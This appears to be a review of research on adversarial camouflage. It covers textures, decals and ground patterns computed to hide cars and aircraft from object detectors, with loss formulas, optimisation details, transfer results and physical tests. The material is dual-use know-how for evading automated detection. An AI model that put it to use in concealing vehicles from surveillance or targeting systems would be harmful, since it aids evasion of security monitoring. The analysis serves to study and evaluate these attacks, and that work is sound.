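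FCA's face colours have to be converted afterwards to make a printable map. The conversion stretches and reshapes the texture after optimisation has ended, so no further update can correct this. RAUCA optimises the UV map directly, but that exposed another fault in the old renderer, which takes a fixed number of colour samples on each face and reads the four nearest map pixels for each sample. If a face covers 10,000 map pixels and has 64 samples, at most 256 of those pixels affect the rendered image. The remaining pixels, at least 9,744, receive no gradient and keep their random starting colours.

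Zhou and colleagues reversed the order. Their program goes through the map pixel by pixel, finds the face to which each pixel belongs and shares the pixel's colour among the eight nearest samples, weighted by distance. It then divides each sample by the total weight it has received. Every pixel now influences the picture and therefore has a gradient. The map changed from mostly noise to a clear pattern, but average AP50 fell only from 9.1% to 8.2%, and it rose slightly on two of the six detectors. The repair changes the texture's appearance more than its effectiveness, though it also lets a designer impose conditions such as smoothness directly on the map that will be printed.

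Another mapping fault is stretching, which *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* reduces before the calculation begins. The designer opens the map in Maya, a 3D modelling program that shows stretched areas in purple and compressed ones in red. Starting at the centre of a panel and working outwards, the designer moves neighbouring points until the colours fade towards grey. Some distortion remains because a curved panel can never lie completely flat.

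This method, PAV-Camou, then renders the car twice. A realistic renderer supplies the surroundings and the unpainted parts, such as the wheels and windows, and a differentiable renderer supplies the painted parts. A mask combines the two images before they go to the detector. PAV-Camou still simplifies the light on the paint, using random changes in brightness and contrast. RAUCA's lighting network addresses this part of the rendering.

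### Reaching every point from every distance

Liang and colleagues offer a separate remedy for each of the two problems they identified, cancelling gradients and sparse updates. Both remedies act on the gradients after the detector has scored the pictures and before the program changes the paint, without altering how the car looks in the pictures.

The remedy for sparse updates is called nearest gradient calibration. After each picture, the program finds the texture points that received no gradient and gives each one the gradient of the nearest point that did, provided the two lie within a set radius. Suppose a picture of a distant car samples only points 10 and 20 in a row of texture, with gradients of +0.3 and −0.1. With a radius of 4, points 11 to 14 also get +0.3, points 16 to 19 get −0.1, and point 15 gets nothing. The distant picture now changes small areas of texture instead of isolated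 dots. Increasing the radius helps at first but eventually does harm, because gradients are copied onto parts of the texture that belong to other surfaces.

For conflicting views, the program sorts the pictures in a batch by loss, so that the view in which the detector still finds the car most easily comes first. It keeps that view's gradient whole. From each later gradient it subtracts whatever lies along the directions already in use:

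$$g_i^{\perp} = g_i - \sum_{j<i} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j^{\perp}}{\lVert g_j^{\perp}\rVert^2}\, g_j^{\perp}$$

The method then averages the adjusted gradients. In an example with a texture of only two colour values, the front view has the higher loss and a gradient of (0.6, 0.2), and the side view has a gradient of (−0.6, 0.4). Their plain average is (0, 0.3). With a step size of 0.1, that update lowers the loss by about 0.006 for the front view and 0.012 for the side view. Subtracting the part of the side view's gradient that opposes the front view's changes it to (−0.18, 0.54) and the average to (0.21, 0.37). The update then lowers the loss by an estimated 0.020 for the front view and 0.002 for the side view.

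The method therefore settles the conflict largely in favour of the harder view. If the two gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the subtraction would remove the easier view's gradient entirely. This is sensible when the camouflage has to work from every angle, but it makes the camouflage less effective from the easier view. The same subtraction also stops the gradients of near-identical views from adding up.

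In the ablation, the baseline method scored 11.75% on YOLOv3. Calibration alone reduced this to 3.45%, conflict handling alone to 8.63%, and both together to 2.16%. On Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to compute the texture, the baseline scored 40.95%, calibration alone 18.33%, conflict handling alone 31.63%, and both together 14.57%. Calibration therefore contributed more on both detectors, and its benefit transferred to Faster R-CNN. It made each update 18% longer, while conflict handling added less than 5%.

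Liang and colleagues compared the finished texture with RAUCA on YOLOv3. Averaged over camera heights, AP50 was 2.2% for their texture and 13.2% for RAUCA; over distances from 5 to 15 metres, it was 2.5% and 16.0%. These gaps are differences in AP50, although the paper's abstract calls them gains in attack success rate. The new texture was still least effective against cameras at ground level, where AP50 was 12.5%, because the bare tyres are in full view.

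The weather results are more surprising, because only RAUCA's designers had modelled the weather, yet the new texture averaged 2.9% across noon, sunset, night, fog and rain, compared with 22.2% for RAUCA. Perhaps a thoroughly optimised texture is strong enough to keep working when the light changes. The comparison may also have put RAUCA at a disadvantage, since the experimenters converted all the textures to one standard map and limited them to the same areas of the car.

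*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2025) keeps the old renderer but changes the training pictures and the loss. To imitate greater distance, it shrinks a street picture and has an image generator fill in the border. It varies the brightness directly. The new part of the loss uses an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers describing its content. The aim is to make a painted car's numbers resemble those of an empty road and differ from those of an ordinary car. The researchers concede that PhyCamo can't handle the blurring of the texture as the camera moves away, so adding distant pictures evidently doesn't solve that problem.

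### Rebuilding a car from photographs

These methods all start from a hand-built 3D model. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by researchers at Sun Yat-sen University, instead reconstructs the car from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting.

Gaussian splatting represents an object as a very large number of soft, translucent blobs. Each blob is densest at its centre and fades outwards along a bell-shaped curve:

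$$g(x) = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the blob's centre and $\Sigma$ sets its size, proportions and tilt, so a blob can be a ball, a thin disc or a needle. For a ball with a spread of 1 cm, the density is 1 at the centre, 0.61 at 1 cm away and 0.14 at 2 cm. Each blob also has an opacity and a colour.

The process begins with photographs of the car from many sides. Software matches details that appear in several photographs and works out a rough cloud of 3D points. The program then places a blob at each point. It draws the blobs from one camera's position, compares the result with the photograph taken there and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the blobs reproduce the car from the original camera positions and from positions between them.

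To draw a picture, the program flattens each blob onto the image as a soft ellipse (the "splat") and blends the ellipses from front to back. Suppose the first blob at some pixel has an opacity of 0.6 and a red value of 0.9, and the one behind it has an opacity of 0.5 and a red value of 0.2. The first contributes 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. That leaves 40% of the view for the second, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.04. The red value so far is 0.58, and 20% of the view remains for anything behind them. The program can also work through this arithmetic backwards to get a gradient of the detector's score for every blob.

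Ordinary Gaussian splatting reproduces highlights and reflections by storing colours that vary with the viewing direction. When an attack changes those colours, it may give the same spot on a door one colour from the left and another from the right, which ordinary paint cannot reproduce. Lou and colleagues had encountered this problem in their earlier method, PGA.

R-PGA separates the paint from the light. Each blob gets one fixed base colour, called its albedo, along with a roughness, a metallic value and a surface direction $n$. The light that reaches the camera from a point is then

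$$L_o = \int_{\Omega} f_r\, L_i\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

The formula adds up the light $L_i$ from every direction $\omega_i$ on the outer side of the surface. The factor $f_r$ is the share that the surface reflects towards the camera, and it depends on the albedo, roughness and metallic value. The last factor reduces light that arrives at a shallow angle. Most of the incoming light comes from an environment map, which is a panorama of the surroundings. The program can replace a sunny panorama with a dim one. The attack changes only the albedo, so the same painted pattern has to work under every panorama.

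The researchers could not treat whole streets this way, because the edges of a scene appear in too few photographs and the reconstruction collapsed. Instead, they used an image-translation network to repaint the background to match the new light. They trained that network on 21,600 image pairs from CARLA, so R-PGA still depends partly on the simulator it was meant to replace.

### Giving the hardest views more practice

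Lou and colleagues also criticise minimising average loss, because a texture with a low average can still fail from a particular angle in a particular light. They mapped the failures of three earlier methods over all camera angles and found that the weak angles were largely the same. The cause seems to be the car's shape and uncovered parts more than any one pattern.

R-PGA divides the combinations of camera height, direction, distance and light into bins and keeps a difficulty score for each. After trying a bin, the program replaces its score with the average of the old score and the new loss. It chooses the next bin with a probability proportional to $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the bin's score. All scores start at 10. If the first trial of a bin gives a loss of 0.9, its score drops to 5.45, and each untried bin is then about 95 times as likely as that one to be chosen next. The program therefore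 tries nearly every bin early on and later concentrates on those where the loss stays high.

The paper offers a proof that this sampling minimises an upper bound on the worst loss. The proof uses the current loss of every bin, but the program uses a running average that may be out of date. The bound is also loose. With 1,000 bins, for example, it may exceed the worst loss by as much as $\ln 1000$, or 6.9, although a detector's confidence in a single picture can't exceed 1. If each score follows the confidence for one picture, the program eventually samples the hardest bin at most 2.7 times as often as the easiest. The method may well help, but the evidence for that is the ablation rather than the proof.

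Each part of R-PGA helped on all six detectors, and separating paint from light helped most. The full method averaged 6.8%. The average rose to 9.7% without the extra sampling of hard views, 10.7% without the repainted backgrounds, and 12.6% without the separation of paint and light.

### Which gains carry over to other detectors

The widest common test of these methods is also in Lou and colleagues' paper. It uses 4,320 CARLA pictures per texture, with six kinds of weather, distances from 5 to 20 metres and camera angles from level to directly overhead. For this test the researchers also rebuilt the car from CARLA pictures, which is fair to the other methods but means the test doesn't measure the advantage of starting from real photographs. The figures are AP50 in percent, and all the textures were computed against YOLOv3.

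| Texture | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 52.5 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 |
| FCA | 49.8 | 65.5 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 68.8 |
| *ACTIVE* | 19.3 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 41.6 |
| RAUCA, first version | 18.7 | 36.4 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 50.8 |
| RAUCA, extended | 11.2 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 13.1 | 3.9 | 40.4 |
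| Gradient calibration | 12.1 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 9.5 | 35.6 |
| PGA | 3.2 | 30.2 | 6.2 | 15.3 | 5.6 | 33.8 |
| R-PGA | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 |

The extended RAUCA beats the first version on all six detectors. It beats gradient calibration by a small margin on YOLOv3 and a large one on YOLOX, but does worse on PVT, a transformer-based detector. PGA and R-PGA differ by less than one point on YOLOv3 but by 27 points on YOLOX, so a test on YOLOv3 alone would have missed most of R-PGA's improvement.

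Even R-PGA left PVT with an AP50 of 25.2%, and it affected two stronger models much less. It lowered AP50 from 89.9% to 74.2% on DINO, a later transformer detector, and from 93.9% to 67.5% on GLIP, which learned to match regions of an image with written descriptions. Lou and colleagues say this effectively compromises advanced vision systems, but that is hard to accept when both models still did better on the camouflaged car than YOLOv3 did on the unpainted one.

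### Why scores from different papers do not form a ranking

Several of the same textures appear in four of these papers, with very different scores on the same detector. Each column gives AP50 on YOLOv3, in percent, from the paper that introduced the method named in the heading. The RAUCA column shows results from the test in unfamiliar weather.

| Texture | RAUCA, extended | Gradient calibration | R-PGA | FPA |
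|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 59.1 | 90.2 | 52.5 | 89.8 |
| FCA | 35.7 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 26.5 |
| *ACTIVE* | 17.6 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 49.7 |
| RAUCA, first version | 9.8 | 13.2 | 18.7 | 20.9 |
| The paper's own texture | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 21.2 |

AP50 for the unpainted car ranges from 52.5% to 90.2% across the tests, partly because they use different pictures. The R-PGA test includes views from directly overhead and the RAUCA test includes dense fog, and YOLOv3 misses many ordinary cars in both. The results still differ when each texture is compared with the unpainted car in its own column. FCA lowers AP50 by 5% of its original value in the R-PGA test, by about 40% in the RAUCA and gradient-calibration tests, and by 70% in the FPA test. The ranking of the textures also changes, with *ACTIVE* easily beating FCA in three columns and losing badly in the fourth.

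The comparison between FPA and RAUCA also depends on which detector each texture was computed against. Li and colleagues present FPA as stronger, and their version computed against YOLOv5 scores lower than RAUCA on all three detectors in their main comparison. But RAUCA's texture was computed against YOLOv3. The FPA version computed against YOLOv3 scored 21.2% on that detector, no better than RAUCA's 20.9%, and did worse than RAUCA on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

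PhyCamo's figures don't belong in either table. Zhang and colleagues report average precision over ten overlap thresholds, from 50% to 95%, which gives lower numbers than AP50 for the same detections. They also rebuilt *ACTIVE* with FCA's older renderer. This is a reasonable way to compare the loss functions alone, but the resulting score doesn't measure *ACTIVE* as Suryanto and colleagues designed it.

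## Patterns that work on unknown detectors and look ordinary to people

Most textures in the last comparison were computed against YOLOv3, and many are brightly coloured. They may therefore fail against an unknown detector, and people who look at the same pictures may notice them. Several Chinese groups work on both problems at once. They attack something that they expect different detectors to have in common. Some also make the paint look like ordinary decoration, while others match it to the landscape.

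### What an attention map shows

In the CAC study, attention maps showed that a model relied on the painted jeep's wheels. Such maps usually come from some version of a technique called Grad-CAM.

Inside a detector, each layer turns the picture into a stack of feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid whose values are high wherever a particular visual feature, such as a dark round shape, appears. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score for "car" depends on each feature map and uses the results as weights:

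$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of positions in it, $y$ is the score, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In an invented example, one feature map responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. At a point on a wheel, the two maps have values of 0.8 and 0.1, so the attention is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.38. At a point in a tree, they have values of 0 and 0.9, so the weighted sum is −0.18 and ReLU sets the attention to 0.

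### How DAS breaks up attention

*Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is based on the idea that different models produce similar attention maps for the same object. If so, a texture that disrupts one model's map should disrupt the others' too. The researchers, all at Beihang University, argue for this similarity partly by analogy with human brains, citing a study of hearing. They also compared four image classifiers' attention maps for a picture of a panda and found them similar.

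This evidence is modest, and *Everywhere Attack* (2025) describes a case where classifiers' attention differs greatly. An attacker altered a picture to make one classifier label it a marmoset, and the alteration was concentrated on the lower part of a flower crown. Three other classifiers attended to quite different regions for that label, and the attack failed on all three. The picture contained no actual marmoset, so the example doesn't refute the claim about real cars, but it does suggest that shared attention should be tested for each task.

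The DAS program renders the car with the current texture and calculates an attention map for it. The map can come from any available model, and for the detector tests the researchers used YOLOv4. The program keeps the pixels above a threshold, groups those that touch into regions, and calculates

$$L_d = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{G_k}{N-N_k}$$

where $K$ is the number of regions, $G_k$ is the sum of the attention values in region $k$, $N_k$ is the number of pixels in that region and $N$ is the number in the whole map.

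Suppose a map of 100 pixels has one hot region of 40 pixels, each with a value of 0.9. The loss is 36/60, or 0.6. If new paint splits this region into four separate ones of 10 pixels each without changing their values, each contributes 9/90 and the loss falls to 0.1. If the values also drop to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.067. Breaking up the attention therefore lowers the loss, as does weakening it. The formula doesn't take into account where the car is, although Wang and colleagues describe the result as moving attention from the car to the background.

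### The picture that DAS keeps on the car

To keep the paint from looking suspicious, DAS starts with an ordinary picture, called the seed image. The researchers used a smiling face, like a sticker someone might put on a car. An edge-finding program marks its outlines, and a second loss penalises changes to the picture:

$$L_e = \lVert(\beta E + 1)\odot(T_{adv}-T_0)\rVert_2^2$$

$T_0$ is the car's texture with the seed image on it, $T_{adv}$ is the altered texture, and $E$ is 1 on the outlines and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta$ set to 8, a change on an outline has a weight of 9 before squaring, so it adds 81 times as much to $L_e$ as the same change elsewhere. The colours inside the face can change a lot while the face stays recognisable. The program minimises $L_d + \lambda L_e$ plus a smoothness term, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the result has to resemble the seed image.

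In simulation, the finished pattern lowered precision by 16 to 24 points on four detectors that the researchers had not used to create it. An ablation on classifiers suggests that part of the effect came from the sticker used as the seed image. ResNet-152 recognised the unpainted car in 73.5% of pictures. When the researchers left out the attention loss, so that the car carried little more than the sticker, accuracy fell to 47.9%. The full method reduced it to 32.5%, so about 26 of the 41 points lost did not depend on the attention loss. On two other classifiers, however, the same sticker made the car slightly easier to recognise.

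The Beihang group later added a third element in *Generate Transferable Adversarial Physical Camouflages via Triplet Attention Suppression* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The program still scatters the model's attention for the true class and keeps the paint looking natural, but it also concentrates the attention for a wrong class. The researchers compare this to lateral inhibition, in which strong activity for one class suppresses the others. Their experiments cover only classification. For hiding a vehicle from a detector, the addition has the same drawback as CAC's false label. It also depends on where a model's attention falls for an object that isn't there, and *Everywhere Attack* found that this differs between models.

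### Treating the car and its background separately

Attack on Separable Attention (ASA), described in *Transferable Physical Attack against Object Detection with Separable Attention* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2022), takes account of where the car is. It suppresses attention on the car and increases it on the background. Six of the paper's eight authors were at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university, and one each at the Chinese Academy of Military Science and Anhui University of Technology.

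The program first cleans the attention map. It randomly flips, shifts and rescales each picture, calculates a map for each version, reverses the changes so that the maps line up, and averages them. Attention on the car stays in the same place, while stray spots move about and fade in the average. The program also combines maps from several layers of the detector, because a small car can vanish from a single coarse layer.

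A mask then divides the map into car and background. The loss for the car is

$$L_{car} = \alpha_1\,\bar{S} + \alpha_2\,\frac{\varphi_k}{\bar{S}}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the average attention on the car and $\varphi_k$ is the average of its $k$ hottest pixels. The researchers set $\alpha_1$ to 5, $\alpha_2$ to 1 and $k$ to 100. If the average is 0.30 and the hottest pixels average 0.60, the loss is 1.5 + 2, or 3.5. Halving the average without touching the hottest pixels raises the loss to 0.75 + 4, or 4.75. Halving both lowers it to 2.75. The second term thus stops the program from dimming most of the car while leaving a few bright spots that a detector could still use. For the background, the same formula has a minus sign, so the program tries to make attention there stronger.

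The car term matters more than the background term on most detectors. With textures computed against YOLOv3, the attack success rate on Faster R-CNN was 76.2% with the car term alone, 24.2% with the background term alone and 83.3% with both. Transfer to YOLOv5 was much weaker, at 31.0%, and Zhang and colleagues list that detector as an unsolved problem. They report large gains over DAS, but they removed DAS's seed image for the comparison, so they tested only its attention loss.

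ASA has no counterpart to the smiling face. Apart from smoothing, its only limit on colour is a non-printability score, which adds up how far each colour in the pattern is from the nearest printable colour. This keeps the pattern printable but doesn't prevent it from being garish.

### Matching the landscape first

In *Differential Evolution based Dual Adversarial Camouflage*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) object that the smiling face used in DAS may look harmless but does not make a car harder to see. Most of the researchers were at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, and several had also worked on FCA. Their method, DE_DAC, starts with traditional camouflage and then adds the attack.

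In its first stage, which uses no detector, the program adjusts the texture of the whole object to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) between pictures of the object and pictures of the scene. The MSE is the average squared difference in colour between corresponding pixels. If a figure's pixels differ from a snowfield by 20 brightness levels out of 255, the MSE is 400, and halving the difference cuts it to 100.

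In the second stage, the program chooses some faces of the 3D model and recalculates only their colours. It lowers YOLOv3's objectness score while penalising colours that differ from the first stage's. The other faces keep their landscape colours, so a designer can limit how much of the object is recoloured to fool the detector.

Those faces can't be chosen by following a gradient, so the researchers use differential evolution, a search by trial and selection. The program starts with 20 random lists of faces, alters and mixes them to make new lists, and computes a texture for each. It replaces an old list only if the new list's texture hides the object better. Ten rounds require about 220 texture calculations. The results suggest that where the pattern goes can matter more than how many faces it covers. In one scene, a search for the best 800 of the model's 1,840 faces gave an attack success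 rate of 67.2%, compared with 59.4% for 800 random faces and 65.1% for 1,600 random faces.

The object in these tests was a computer-generated person, not a vehicle. Sun and colleagues show cars, trucks and planes only as examples, and they made no physical tests. They placed the figure in a winter valley, a forest and a desert, and allowed the program to alter every face in the main comparison:

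| Texture | Winter: MSE | Winter: success (%) | Forest: MSE | Forest: success (%) | Desert: MSE | Desert: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clothing | 858 | 0 | 729 | 0 | 1,377 | 0 |
| First stage only | 252 | 27.4 | 169 | 31.2 | 118 | 70.2 |
| Both stages | 327 | 74.6 | 299 | 76.2 | 525 | 90.0 |

"Success" is the attack success rate on YOLOv3. A texture that only matched the desert, with no adversarial component, hid the figure in 70% of pictures. The researchers say that the second stage doesn't impair naturalness. That is roughly true of the winter scene, but in the desert the second stage more than quadrupled the colour difference.

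The texture transferred much better to some detectors than to others. In the winter scene, its success rate was 93.2% on YOLOv5 but only 41.8% on Faster R-CNN. In the desert scene, a rival method did better on Faster R-CNN, with 33.0% against 22.6%, although the paper claims the highest success rate on every detector.

### Attacking a general image model

In *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University combine several of these ideas in UYE. The first stage matches the car to its surroundings, as in DE_DAC. The second stage lowers attention on the car and raises it on the background, as in ASA, but takes its attention maps from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model trained on images without human labels, instead of from a detector.

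In the researchers' examples, DINOv2 usually located objects more accurately than YOLOv8, but it sometimes highlighted the background instead. To correct this, they trained a small additional network on photographs with outlined objects. In an ablation, adding this network halved the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on the painted car, from 13.8% to 6.9%. The program also calculates maps for four overlapping parts of each picture and combines them with the map for the whole picture.

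The other new component is a network that predicts how natural a camouflaged object looks. The researchers trained it on 5,000 ratings from GPT-4o, a larger commercial model that can interpret images. The texture program can then follow the network's gradient towards paint that should get a higher rating.

The method computes the texture without using a detector, so every detector in the test is a black box. The table gives AP50 in percent for four of these detectors and the average naturalness score that volunteers gave each texture.

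| Texture | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | Grounding DINO | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original paint | 47.9 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.6 | – |
| Background match only | 24.7 | 45.2 | 54.0 | 34.1 | – |
| *CAMOU* | 31.0 | 29.8 | 44.8 | 22.5 | 2.4 |
| DAS | 12.0 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| FCA | 15.1 | 21.2 | 27.8 | 20.2 | 3.7 |
| ASA, journal version | 18.2 | 29.1 | 47.8 | 23.2 | 4.8 |
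| DAC (DE_DAC without the search) | 23.5 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 25.2 | 6.1 |
| UYE | 13.7 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 12.0 | 6.0 |

UYE disrupted the detectors about as much as FCA or more, and people rated it almost as natural as DAC. No other texture in the table combined the two as well. But the detectors scored only 48% to 61% on the unpainted car, so many of the pictures were difficult even without camouflage. Results were also mixed on a toy truck covered in printed paper. YOLOv8 detected the truck better with UYE than without it, scoring 83.8% against 73.9%, while Grounding DINO's score fell from 92.2% to 80.2%.

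### Repainting the vehicle in a photograph

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack*, from Carnegie Mellon University, Florida State University and the US Army Research Laboratory, creates natural-looking camouflage by using Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the vehicle in a real photograph. A companion network keeps the vehicle's pattern of light and dark to preserve its shape. The new style comes either from the pixels just around the vehicle or from something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a motorway. As in DE_DAC, training starts with appearance and adds a detector later.

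*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* reports that camouflage trained against Faster R-CNN transferred strongly to other models. On everyday photographs, AP50 fell from 90.7% to 39.0% for YOLOv8 and from 91.4% to 40.0% for ViTDet, a transformer-based detector. When multimodal language models, which take both images and text, were asked whether a vehicle was present, their accuracy fell from 87.5% to 31.8%.

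These figures are not directly comparable with UYE's, because the generator makes a new design for every photograph, while UYE has to find one texture that works from all sides of a car. The editing method's designers acknowledge that it does not model 3D shape, materials or changes of viewpoint, and that a moving vehicle would need continual repainting to match its immediate surroundings. Its results show how well a pattern can hide a vehicle in one picture, which is easier than hiding a real vehicle.

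### What people were asked

The human studies measure different things. For DAS, Wang and colleagues surveyed 106 people through a crowdsourcing site and report a naturalness figure of 60.4%, compared with 39.6% to 43.4% for three other methods. They also asked people to identify the painted object, and 49.6% chose the correct class for DAS, the highest share among the three methods included. The researchers count this as a success because the paint had not made the car look strange, although it would be a failure for someone trying to hide a car.

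Xie and colleagues had 20 volunteers rate pictures from 100 randomly chosen camera and lighting settings, and DAS did much worse. In their main comparison it scored 2.6, behind every texture except *CAMOU*. This may be partly because they covered all visible surfaces with each pattern, whereas DAS originally covered only part of the car. A single smiling face on a door could pass for decoration more easily than a whole car in altered colours.

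The ratings are also rather unstable. Xie and colleagues surveyed volunteers twice with the same set-up, first to check GPT-4o's judgement and then to compare the finished methods. Two patterns based on natural-looking pictures each scored about 5.4 in the first survey, but only 3.7 and 3.5 in the second. The gap of about 0.1 between DAC and UYE is too small to be meaningful given shifts of that size.

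GPT-4o's ratings followed the volunteers' more closely when the researchers told it to work in steps and gave it reference pictures. The correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the correlation was calculated from the average scores of only seven methods, so it is weak evidence of agreement on individual pictures. GPT-4o's high score for UYE is weak evidence too, because the program had optimised the texture to score well on a network trained on GPT-4o's ratings. The volunteers' scores are a more independent check.

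In the study of edited photographs, participants chose the version whose style best matched the reference area. When the reference was the vehicle's immediate surroundings, they preferred the new method in 53.1% of cases and the closest rival in 36.5%. When it was an object typical of the scene, the shares were 85.3% and 11.7%. A vehicle that matches the reference well can still look out of place. The reference for car parks was a tree, and a car with the colours of a tree may stand out among other parked cars.

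None of these questions measures whether people find the vehicle or how quickly they do so. Xie and colleagues mention average detection time as a standard measure of camouflage but did not use it. The only evidence for the claim in DE_DAC's title that it fools human eyes is the colour difference.

### What a natural look costs

Most of these methods lose some attack strength when they are designed to look more natural. For UYE, AP50 on YOLOv8 was 12.4% without either naturalness term and 21.8% with the settings the researchers chose. When they held the texture much closer to the background pattern, AP50 rose to 43.9%, almost the same as for background matching alone.

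DAS lost less of its attack strength, but it also gained less in naturalness. Adding the naturalness term raised Inception-v3's accuracy on the painted car only from 36.5% to 39.9%. The car's structural similarity to an unaltered picture, on a scale where 1 means identical, rose from 0.69 to 0.76. Stronger settings raised the similarity above 0.99, but the attack then lost most of its effect.

*ACTIVE*, a South Korean paper, is a useful comparison because it uses the same simulator but defines "natural" differently. Suryanto and colleagues, some of them at the country's Agency for Defense Development, find the most common colours in the background pictures and penalise each point of the texture for its distance from the nearest of these colours. The formula is the non-printability score with background colours in place of printable ones. Adding this penalty to the smoothness term raised AP50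 on YOLOv3 from 20.2% to 28.2%, which means the attack became weaker by about 8 points. This is close to UYE's loss of 9, though the tests differ.

*ACTIVE* still transferred fairly well. Suryanto and colleagues computed the texture on five kinds of car and tested it on five others, in new scenes and on detectors they had not attacked. On YOLOv7, AP50 was 92.5% for unpainted cars, 85.7% for a random pattern and 41.6% for *ACTIVE*. On PVT, AP50 for *ACTIVE* was 51.5%. The researchers compare the pattern to graffiti and concede that it is still abstract, so even with background colours it looks more like decoration than concealment.

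Their tests also included a simple camouflage pattern that was not optimized against any detector. It lowered AP50 more than the random pattern did on five of six detectors, bringing YOLOv7 down to 69.6%. As with the desert figure in DE_DAC, some of the effect on detectors came from ordinary camouflage, which does not look any less natural to people.

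## Hiding aircraft and vehicles from overhead cameras

The textures described so far have to work from all sides of a car. A satellite or high-flying drone usually looks almost straight down, so flat printed patterns become practical again. Designers can put them on the target or on the ground beside it. But each object fills only a small part of the picture, so most of a pattern's detail disappears.

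### What a camera can resolve from above

Analysts describe the resolution of an overhead image by its ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 0.3 metres, which is typical of sharp commercial satellite images, a 35-metre aircraft spans about 117 pixels and a 4.5-metre car spans 15. A patch 1 metre square spans about 3 pixels each way and fills about 11 in total. Each pixel averages the colours over a 30 cm square, so finer detail in the patch is lost.

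Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, put this limit into a formula:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Here $R$ is the number of colour squares along one side of the patch, $s$ is the patch's width in metres, $g$ is the ground sample distance, and $\rho$ is the number of squares that fit across one image pixel. Their simulated decal has 256 squares across 2 metres, and their camera's ground sample distance is 5.6 cm, so about 7 squares fit across each pixel and the decal is 36 pixels wide. At 30 cm, 38 squares would fit across each pixel and the decal would be only 7 pixels wide. Their program blurs the decal by a matching amount before passing the picture to the models, so the calculation doesn't rely on detail that the camera would lose.

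Camera tilt matters much less for a patch on a flat roof than for one on a car door. From 20 degrees off the vertical, the roof patch looks only 6% narrower. Heading is a bigger problem, because vehicles and aircraft can point in any direction in the image, while many detectors draw boxes parallel to the image's edges. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide fills a box of 8 square metres when parked parallel to an edge. When the car is turned by 45 degrees, the box grows to about 20 square metres, more than half of it ground. Haze also weakens contrast, as fog did in RAUCA's training pictures.

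Aircraft vary in size far more than cars do. Lu and colleagues, whose 2021 work is cited by Shrestha and colleagues, observed that a patch small enough not to cover a small aircraft is too small to affect a large one. They therefore scaled the patch to the target.

Some research avoids all these difficulties by altering the image file instead of the scene. CamoNet, despite its name, changes only image pixels. An attacker using this method must be able to edit the picture after the camera has taken it, as Shrestha and colleagues point out about other work of this kind.

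### Printed patterns on real cars in Adelaide

An Australian experiment, reported by Du, Chen and colleagues in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), set the precedent for outdoor tests. They printed patterns on coated paper and placed cameras on the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and on a drone at 60 metres to film cars carrying the patterns. They had full access to the weights of the detector they attacked, a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead pictures of cars.

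One layout tested was a sheet measuring 1,189 by 841 mm on the car's roof. The other left the car bare and used three strips on the ground around it, each 3.2 metres long and 20 cm wide, so that a driver could park inside the pattern. For both layouts, the program minimised the highest objectness score in the picture, plus terms for smoothness and printable colours.

In edited photographs of the street below the building, the strips cut the average objectness score by 81%, compared with 71% for the roof sheet. In physical tests outdoors, the roof sheet worked better. Du and colleagues divided each car's average score with the pattern by its average score without it. For two cars in the street, this ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 with the roof sheet. With the strips, the ratios were 0.43 and 0.75. A car that normally scores 0.90 would therefore score between 0.18 and 0.31 with the roof sheet,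 and 0.39 or 0.67 with the strips. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the car at 0.67.

The drone results varied widely between cars. With roof sheets, the ratio was 0.21 for a blue car, 0.51 for a grey one and 0.75 for a white one. The blue car stood in the shade and the others in the sun, so the test can't separate the effects of colour and light. The researchers say the cost of outdoor work, including aviation approval, kept them from trying every combination.

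It is also unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from the computed pattern. In edited pictures of the car park, a sheet of random colours on the roof cut the score by 51% and the computed sheet cut it by 88%, but the researchers didn't film any cars carrying random sheets.

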